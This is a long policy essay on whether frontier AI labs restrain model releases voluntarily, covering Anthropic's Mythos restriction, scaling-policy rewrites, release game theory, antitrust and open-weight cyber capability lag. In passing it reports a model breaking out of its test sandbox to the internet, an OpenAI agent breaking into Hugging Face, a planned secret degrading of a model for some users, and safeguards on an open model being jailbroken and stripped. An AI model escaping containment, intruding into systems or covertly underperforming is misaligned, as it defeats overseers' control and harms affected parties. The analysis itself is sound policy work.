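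A company can also be sincere about safety and profit from it. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery, makes this case with two policies that came with Fable 5. Anthropic began keeping all customers' usage data for 30 days, which it said would help it catch attempts to bypass the safeguards. It promised not to train on the data, but the article notes that the data would be extremely valuable for training. Anthropic also planned to secretly make the model less useful to anyone developing frontier language models, saying this would avoid speeding up less careful developers. It soon decided to hand such work openly to a weaker model instead. Both policies could also help Anthropic against its competitors.

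Stratechery accepts that Anthropic believes the reasons it gives, and thinks the cautious release of Mythos was justified. But it notes that the company's principles regularly match its business interests, and calls this "the most beautiful coincidence in the world". If that is right, most of Anthropic's decisions are weak evidence of what it would do when its principles and business interests conflict.

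Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is more informative. The company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In February the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence secretary labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued and, according to analysts at Fudan University, estimated the cost at billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. The lawsuit gave it reason to estimate high, and the dispute was about how a customer could use a model, not whether to release one. Still, Anthropic accepted a serious commercial risk to keep rules it had set itself.

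The argument that Anthropic acted with a stock market listing in mind rests mainly on timing. On 1 June, a week after a funding round valued it at $965 billion, the company filed confidentially for a share listing. Three days later it published a report calling for leading labs to slow or pause frontier training together. The Fudan analysis argues that a reputation for safety distinguishes Anthropic from its competitors and supports its valuation. But the company had restricted Mythos eight weeks before the filing, and it released Fable 5 eight days after it. A listing gives a company reason both to look responsible and to sell its best product, so the dates alone do not show which motive was stronger.

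Fear of lawsuits probably played some part. Innes and Sam (2008) list avoiding future liability among the possible motives of companies that voluntarily cut pollution, along with deterring boycotts, raising rivals' costs and attracting fewer inspections. There is little direct evidence of this motive at the AI labs, since a company has little reason to announce that it is afraid of being sued. If the prospect of lawsuits did hold Anthropic and OpenAI back, that would help Lyons's case, because existing law was already providing some of the restraint a mandate would, at least for developers that American courts can reach.

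### Restraint to avoid regulation

Companies may also hold back to avoid regulation, which makes it harder to cite their restraint as an argument against regulating them.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how companies can use voluntary restraint to avoid a law. People who want the law have to organise and press politicians to act, so companies can prevent a campaign by doing enough that the law would no longer be worth that effort.

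Suppose, for illustration, that a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost 4. If companies do nothing, a campaign brings a net gain of 6, so the public campaigns. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth 7, the law would add only 3, less than the campaign would cost. The public then doesn't campaign, and the companies avoid the law by providing most of its benefits. But if a campaign cost 12, the public would never start one, and the companies would have no need to restrain themselves.

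Maxwell and his co-authors also found evidence of this behaviour in data on toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation, and found that companies cut their toxic releases more when the threat grew. The measure is indirect, since a stronger environmental movement may also change what customers and employees expect of a company.

If the threat of a law causes restraint, the restraint cannot show that the threat is unnecessary. If Congress ruled out regulation because the labs had behaved well, it might remove the reason for their good behaviour. This does not show that Congress should pass a mandate, because in the model the threat alone is sometimes enough, and the public then does not have to campaign for a law. But the threat has to remain believable, so people cannot treat the restraint it produces as a reason to abandon it.

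### April compared with the autumn

The dates of the episodes give some idea of how much the threat of government intervention mattered. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview on 7 April, Washington was not known to have intervened in any model's release, and the administration aimed to leave the industry alone as far as possible. The first known intervention came about three weeks later. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that officials objected to a wider rollout, so they wanted more restriction than Anthropic did.

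Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the April decision to hold Mythos back either, according to a footnote in the system card. The decision is therefore the best evidence that a lab will withhold a model without being made to. That evidence is limited because Anthropic was already in conflict with the Pentagon, was discussing the model with officials, and could expect new rules if Mythos helped criminals cause serious damage. There is also no written rule to ensure that the company would make the same decision next time.

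By the autumn, the US government had shown that it would intervene. On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, it barred foreign nationals from using that model or Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted them at the end of the month after a review.

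OpenAI came under similar pressure. In late June the White House asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners, Egypt Independent's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026) reported. Officials approved access customer by customer, according to NBC Palm Springs' *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model* (2026). OpenAI complied but said this should not become the normal way to release a model. GPT-5.6 should not count as a case of voluntary withholding, even though no law required the company to agree.

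The pressure continued through the summer. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) described the administration deciding which organisations could use the newest models, though a White House official denied that it approved releases. The government had still not published its voluntary testing framework in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted. On 25 September, Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) carried a report that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners abroad.

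OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra three days later. The company presented this as its own decision and cited concerns about deception, whereas the government had mostly worried about hacking and foreign access. That makes official pressure a less likely explanation. But OpenAI knew by then that the government could force a model off the market within hours, and it had good reason to avoid another public incident. Anthropic's delay in November came after the White House accord and the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. The autumn decisions are better evidence of how labs behave under a threat of regulation than of how they would behave without it.

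### What costly restraint establishes

Defenders of the labs can reply that any company can talk about safety, but few would give up sales for it. An action is a *credible signal* of some quality if someone without that quality would lose too much by imitating it. The computer scientist David Bau made an argument of this kind in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), the day after Anthropic announced the Mythos restriction. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 had felt like theatre to him because the company had nothing at stake. Anthropic, by contrast, had fast-growing revenue and was competing fiercely with OpenAI. It was also responding to an incident during testing, when the model broke out of its sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it, and reached the open internet.

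This is a good argument about Anthropic. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a company that takes danger seriously would make such a decision 80% of the time, and an indifferent company 10% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 8, which would raise someone's confidence that the company takes danger seriously from 50% to about 89%. The same decision can therefore be strong evidence that Anthropic cares about safety and weak evidence about developers in general.

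How much a case of restraint proves depends on what it cost the lab, which outsiders cannot measure. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially. But the company appeared to be ahead of its competitors, which makes a short delay easier to bear than it would be for a company trying to catch up. Anthropic also sold access to its partners and had a public version on sale nine weeks later.

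Even a very costly delay would be better evidence of Anthropic's motives than of its judgement, which was wrong about Fable 5's safeguards. A government reviewer might have made the same mistake, but there is still a case for a second opinion even when a developer is sincere.

Bau also hoped that Anthropic's example would spread. Amodei has long argued that a safety-conscious lab should build the most powerful AI first so that it can set the norms for everyone else. If that works, the Mythos decision influences other developers as well as showing how one of them behaved. OpenAI's restraint in August and September fits this account, though the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI its own reasons to be careful. Similar decisions by Google, Meta or SpaceXAI would be stronger evidence. Bau wrote that the strategy was working "at least so far", but expected Wall Street and the national security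 establishment to push for a quick end to Anthropic's pause.

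## Whether restraint survives competition

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview while it appeared to be ahead of its competitors, but leads among the top labs are short. If companies show restraint only while they are comfortably ahead, their decisions in 2026 are weak evidence of what they will do when a rival is about to overtake them.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers have each built a dangerous model. Each must decide, without knowing what the other will do, whether to release it or hold it back. The table gives one developer's payoff in each case. The numbers are invented, and the other developer faces the same ones.

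| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3 | 1 |
| Developer releases | 4 | 2 |

If its rival holds back, a developer earns 4 by releasing and 3 by holding back. If its rival releases, the developer earns 2 by releasing and 1 by holding back. Each developer therefore does better by releasing whatever the other does, so both release and earn 2 each, although they would have earned 3 each if both had held back. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. It can happen even if neither developer is reckless and both wish that neither had released.

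Real developers face each other repeatedly, which can change the result. Suppose each holds back until the other releases, and one release ends the cooperation for good. A developer that releases gains 1 in the current round but loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 2 instead of 3. If one unit of payoff in the next round is worth *d* today (the *discount factor*), the later losses add up to *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … = *d*/(1 − *d*). This sum equals the gain of 1 when *d* = 0.5, so a developer does at least as well by holding back if *d* is 0.5 or higher.

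AI developers may not meet this condition. A company that expects the first very powerful system to settle the race has little reason to care about later rounds. Cheating may also go unnoticed. If a developer can secretly use a dangerous model for two rounds before its rival reacts, it gains 1 twice, and *d* must be at least about 0.71 for restraint to hold. Internal use is much easier to hide than a public release, so evaluators inside the companies could make mutual restraint more stable.

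A reward for holding back could remove the dilemma. Suppose that a developer that holds back also gains *R* in reputation, for example with customers or recruits. If the rival holds back, the developer's payoff is 3 + *R* from holding back and 4 from releasing. If the rival releases, the payoffs are 1 + *R* and 2. When *R* is greater than 1, holding back is therefore better whatever the rival does. A smaller reward still helps when the game repeats, because the discount factor needed to sustain restraint falls to (1 − *R*)/2. With *R* = 0.5, it is 0.25.

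### Amodei's race to the top

Dario Amodei believes that something like this reward exists, and he calls its effect a "race to the top". In his view, a company that behaves responsibly attracts better staff and puts pressure on its competitors to match it. His evidence comes mostly from hiring. He writes in his November essay that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down about it. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media.

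He also concedes that commercial pressure in the other direction is "very real". The race to the top works best for the leading company, but a company that stays in the lead speeds up the whole field.

This claim comes from someone whose strategy depends on its being true, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Some of it has outside support. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) acknowledges in footnotes that two of its kinds of safety report parallel Anthropic's policy and that Meta's framework helped shape its criteria. Staff also seem to have some influence. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, links OpenAI's more cautious mood in September partly to resignations and warnings from former researchers.

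But publishing a safety report costs a company far less than holding back its best model. The reward might easily be large enough to get more companies to publish reports without being large enough to keep them holding back models. Anthropic's own safety framework is a good test because it once contained a promise to hold back a model.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not provide the safeguards a model's abilities required. The policy influenced other companies much as Amodei had hoped. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and eleven companies have now done so, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI.

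The promise had an exception from the start. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, though it promised to press the US government to regulate the risk.

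On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which no longer contained the pause commitment. The same day, it first let staff use an early version of Mythos widely, though nothing public connects the two decisions.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced the new version. First, the thresholds had turned out to be vaguer than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished. Second, the federal government had moved slowly on safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research institute, found that protection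 against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

A fear of ending up with the payoff of 1 lay behind these reasons. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic argued that if it paused and others did not, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose the ability to do safety research. It also thought the old policy discouraged honesty, since admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger a very expensive pause.

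The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse as a firm commitment, but made stronger security against theft by governments a recommendation to the industry. It also promised to publish a list of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

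Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They thought that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They valued the new risk reports, especially because they can cover models used internally, though Anthropic still mostly evaluates itself. They also argued that if competition was the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation, which it did later in the year.

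Williams and Freund read the change as also reversing Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals do so or if it has a clear lead. The starting point matters in a repeated game because two developers that copy each other will both keep holding back if they start that way, but will both keep releasing if they start by releasing and each waits for the other to change. One provision of the new policy works against this by having Anthropic make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards, provided the cost is comparable.

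By the end of May, three smaller updates had followed, and none restored the commitment. The first, on 2 April, clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, according to the policy's public change log (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic restricted Mythos five days later.

### OpenAI's clause on less careful rivals

OpenAI added a similar escape clause to its framework in April 2025, six months after Anthropic had widened its own. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. Under the conditions in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, conclude that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune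 (2025) reported that critics still saw the clause as part of a race to the bottom, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI.

The conditions limit when OpenAI can use the clause, and the duty to announce its use would give critics a chance to object. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions. Also, if several companies have such a clause, a single careless release could allow all of them to show less restraint.

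In the same framework, OpenAI promises to halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards, which is the kind of promise that Anthropic dropped. That promise prompted the pause in August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that Astra had reached that level and described the stronger safeguards prepared for release. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, so the promise led to real changes but delayed the product by weeks at most.

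The promise may not last in its present form. OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's announcement about Astra still linked to the April 2025 version. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, and OpenAI was adding monitoring and security at the time. Still, both companies chose to rewrite their rules just as their models approached the levels at which those rules would burden them most.

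| Policy | Promise to pause | Effect of less careful rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (September 2023) | Yes | Could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, version 2 (October 2024) | Yes | Could lower its safeguards to reflect theirs |
| Anthropic, version 3 (February 2026) | No | Does not have to adopt the strongest safeguards alone |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Yes, at the Critical level | Can adjust its requirements, under conditions |

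### How companies kept an earlier set of promises

Starting in 2023, 16 companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and checked them against what each company had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

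The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83.3% and Apple worst with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17% and eleven scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company could have kept a promise without getting any credit. That is especially likely for security, where publishing the details might help an attacker. Some commitments also made little sense for the several signatories that do not mainly develop models. The scores therefore do not prove that companies broke half their promises. They also do not show how much of the good behaviour the promises caused, because some companies might have done the same things anyway.

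The low score for security shows a problem with relying on reputation to reward restraint. Customers and recruits can reward only what they can see, and most of these companies gave them no way to tell whether the model weights were secure. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be more precise and require companies to publish proof that they have kept them.

### The British testers and Mythos 5.1

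A company can also withdraw from an arrangement that has worked well. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Anthropic's earlier models before release, but Anthropic did not give it access to Mythos 5.1, which came out on 1 September 2026. Citing the Financial Times, Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out. Similar American organisations did get access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models.

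When Anthropic announced the model, it said that only a set of US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad. The government's role became clearer later that month, when Stan (2026), citing Politico, reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. An administration official said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

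The UK government announced on 12 October that the institute would keep its early access. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, was very confident that it could test the latest models but cautious about how long the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

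The episode is weak evidence that competition undermines restraint, because Anthropic seems to have acted on the government's wishes and gained no obvious advantage over OpenAI. It is better evidence that voluntary testing is fragile, because Britain had no legal right to see the model and had to regain access through diplomacy.

### What the labs did under pressure

The written promises became weaker, but the labs' conduct did not simply follow them, since a company can hold back without a promise or find a reason to go ahead despite one. Anthropic restricted Mythos six weeks after dropping its pause commitment. OpenAI slowed Astra in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, while its escape clause was still in its framework.

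Anthropic did not immediately exploit OpenAI's caution. On 14 August, a week after OpenAI announced that it was slowing Astra, Anthropic maintained that its own most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described this as a reversal of the two companies' usual roles. By early September, Anthropic had disclosed a training pause of its own. This looks like the matching that Amodei predicts, but Anthropic's models had also caused security incidents, which gave it a reason to pause regardless of what OpenAI did.

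Restraint did cost money. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had "incurred great cost" in making its August changes. In September, Sam Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that US companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). That confidence is the kind of reward the game requires, but all the developers share it, including any that did nothing to earn it.

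Siddiqui reports that when OpenAI released Astra after the delay, the model used so much computing power that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. This suggests that a delay of a few weeks loses few customers. It does not show that customers reward restraint, since they were paying for a model that OpenAI had released.

Investors' reactions are similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its training delay in November, but the rise may have had other causes, and a short delay to a model that did not yet exist would hardly affect the company's near-term sales. No leading lab has yet held back its best model for long enough to lose its position, so nobody knows how customers or investors would respond if one did.

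The companies doubt that they can restrain themselves alone for long. Anthropic wrote in February that it had been able to adopt its current safeguards without waiting for others, but that this might not remain true for more capable models. On 30 November OpenAI called for shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*. It argued that a lab that holds back by itself can lose ground, and it described its own pause as putting it at a competitive disadvantage, according to the summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes to slow frontier AI development through joint action by the labs, combined with "government interventions that shift incentives". Companies have an interest in rules that also bind their rivals, but their account of the problem closely matches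 the game.

### Why antitrust law gets in the way

The obvious solution is for the developers to all agree to hold back. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, Siddiqui reports, though a consensus would be hard to reach. Such an agreement could also be illegal.

The game leaves out the customers, who miss out on a better product when both developers hold back. To them, an agreement to delay dangerous models may look much like an agreement to save money by competing less. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face criminal charges, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

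A sincere concern for safety is not necessarily a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because Congress had decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI labs that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a rather similar claim.

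Some kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Each company can decide by itself to hold back, even in response to a rival doing the same. Competitors can also lobby together for a law. Courts are generally more tolerant of common safety standards than of agreements to limit output, but companies can abuse standards too. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1988, makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a fire safety association's meeting with 230 new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code, and the proposal to allow plastic lost by four votes. A safety standard written by three leading labs would invite suspicion that they meant to exclude a competitor.

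The legal risk materialized on 18 September 2026, when chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

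The plaintiffs may find their case hard to prove. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), they need facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, not just similar behavior by competitors. Executives who call publicly for regulation are also exercising a right to petition the government. But even a weak lawsuit can make company lawyers nervous about the conversations that a joint pause would require. The companies can more safely watch each other and respond, as in the repeated game, but then each has to guess what the other will treat as a breach.

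The government can remove much of this risk. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment under official supervision, and gave them a defence against antitrust claims. It could also impose the same limit on every developer by law, so that the companies would not need an agreement.

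## Open-weight and foreign developers

An American law could impose the same limits on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it could not require a company in Beijing to hold back a model. No government can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. If any developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, restraint by the others does little to keep its dangerous abilities from criminals. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, told Axios in June that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market" (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*).

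### The unilateralist's curse

A developer need not be reckless to make such a release. In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) argue that when each member of a well-meaning group can take a step that affects everyone, and each acts on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is good for the group. Suppose that publishing a model would do more harm than good, and that several developers each estimate the harm with some error. Those whose estimates are accurate or too high will hold back, so the one that publishes will be the one that underestimated the harm most. With more developers, the largest underestimate is likely to be larger.

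The earlier calculation with five companies works for any number. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of releasing a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 15 developers can each build a model with a given capability, and each independently has a 10% chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one does is about 79%. If two of the 15 would never release one, the chance is still about 75%. Restraint by two companies makes far more difference when few others have the capability.

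| Developers with the capability | Chance of a release if each has a 10% probability | Chance if two of them never would |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 0% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 27% |
| 15 | 79% | 75% |

These numbers hold only if the developers decide independently. If all 15 had the same information and always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a release would be 10%. But a company whose business is publishing weights may be almost certain to release, and one such company brings the chance close to 100% whatever the others do. The formula also counts all releases equally, although a service with safeguards, such as Fable 5, is much less dangerous than a downloadable model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

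Bostrom and his co-authors recommend a principle of conformity, which would discourage people from acting alone when others in their position disagree. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay in reply, argues the opposite, and supporters of open weights can cite a good example. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to defend itself when an OpenAI agent broke into its systems, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. When many developers decide independently, a harmful release becomes more likely, but so does the release of a useful model that more cautious developers would wrongly have kept back.

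### How far behind open-weight models are

The value of a lab's restraint depends on how long other developers take to match its capabilities. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It tested models on 70 short security tasks and on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model must break into step by step. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, roughly matched the best closed models of February on the short tasks and a closed model from the previous November on the ranges. AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

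The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be similar to that of a closed model from February. According to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by an average of four months in general ability, but by longer in hacking.

| Tester | Published | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
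|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The best since January | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

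Estimates of the lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer figure may better reflect general ability.

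The figures also measure the lag from the closed model's release. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos widely six weeks before the public heard of it, so open-weight developers are further behind the leading labs' internal models than behind the models those labs sell.

### Whether a downloadable model has matched Mythos

In July, Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, trailed leading closed models on two tests of cyberattack ability. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Mythos Preview had done so in three of ten, and a later version in six, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In the other test, models had to build attacks on 41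 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best closed models were able to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights later that month. According to Z.ai's own results, reported by Baptista and Chen, the model was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws and confirming they were real (84.5% against 83.8%), but clearly worse at turning flaws into working attacks (54.4% against 78.0%). CAISI had earlier measured GLM-5.2 at 24% on the second test. Z.ai built both models on the same base and got the improvement from further training.

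Anthropic then ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) was more cautious in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, and Barry's figure also suggests that GLM-5.3 fell just short of Mythos Preview. Six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release, the best closed models on sale were those that preceded Mythos Preview.

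The evidence on Kimi K3.1 Pro is clearer. Moonshot launched the model in late October and released the weights in November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the two models did about equally well on three new test networks. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small corporate network with up-to-date antivirus software in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, Kimi succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. A successful run on the harder version cost about $42. Neither model could break into the third network, which had no known weaknesses.

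The models made so few attempts that the small differences between them mean little. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders, and AISI did not test how well Kimi builds exploits. Still, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a downloadable model came close to it at building exploits. About seven months after the announcement, another downloadable model matched Mythos Preview's successor at attacking simulated networks.

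### What open-weight developers test and publish

Z.ai, which had no part in the American argument, voluntarily held back its model's weights for about two weeks in August to finish security assessments. It gave selected partners access first and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Reuters that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Z.ai's announcement echoed Anthropic's language about Project Glasswing, which is some evidence for Dario Amodei's view that one lab's example can influence others. Z.ai had also become more open about risk. CAISI noted that the company had published no hacking results of its own for GLM-5.2, but it did so for GLM-5.3.

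The safeguards were nevertheless weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts using simple techniques, none of which worked on Anthropic's guarded models. They work for a competitor, but others have found similar weaknesses in Chinese open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and sensitive biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. Even strong refusals would not last long. About a week after Z.ai released GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and cheaper version, the blogger jyn (2026) pointed to a copy from which another group had removed the refusals, in *we have a year to fix security everywhere*.

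Moonshot tried to limit its model's skill at exploiting software flaws in a way that is harder to undo. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company removed security-related material from two stages of training before the open release, then compared the released model with a version trained on everything. On an internal test of building exploits for recent flaws, the full version succeeded in 90.5% of cases and the released one in 81.0%. Few developers publish such a comparison. The removal had little effect because much of the skill comes from general training in programming.

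Moonshot defends the release by saying that open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Because this rule concerns relative danger, it would allow a developer to publish a model of any strength if a closed lab had released a stronger one a few months earlier. The leading labs' release schedules would then partly determine when open-weight developers felt free to follow.

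Western companies publish weights as well. Paris-based Mistral released its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December, pitching it as an American alternative to Chinese models. A developer's nationality matters here mainly because it determines which country's laws can stop the release.

### What a national mandate could reach

Castro argues against mandatory review because other countries would keep building frontier models, and Americans could download the open ones. He compares this to the debate over end-to-end encryption, where restricting mainstream American providers would do little to stop determined criminals from getting the same protection elsewhere. In his view, mandatory review would impose compliance costs on American companies and make the world hardly any safer.

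Castro is right that an American reviewer could not have stopped Z.ai. But Anthropic's example does not bind Z.ai either, so the same objection applies equally to relying on voluntary restraint. A mandate would at least cover more companies. Suppose that an American law stopped nine of the 15 developers in the earlier example from releasing the dangerous capability. The chance that at least one of the other six would release it is about 47%, down from 75% when only two companies hold back. Castro's objection is therefore a stronger argument that a national mandate is insufficient than that it is useless, though a mandate's burdens are harder to justify if it achieves less.

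The U.S. government can most easily enforce its orders against American companies. In June, Axios reports, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes' notice to take down Fable 5 and Mythos. It could not have withdrawn a model such as Ergo after Amazon had published the weights. A power to order withdrawal may work nearly as well as advance approval for closed models, but a regulator can only stop the spread of an open-weight model by acting before its release. The case for mandatory review is therefore stronger for open-weight models than for the models whose restriction started the debate.

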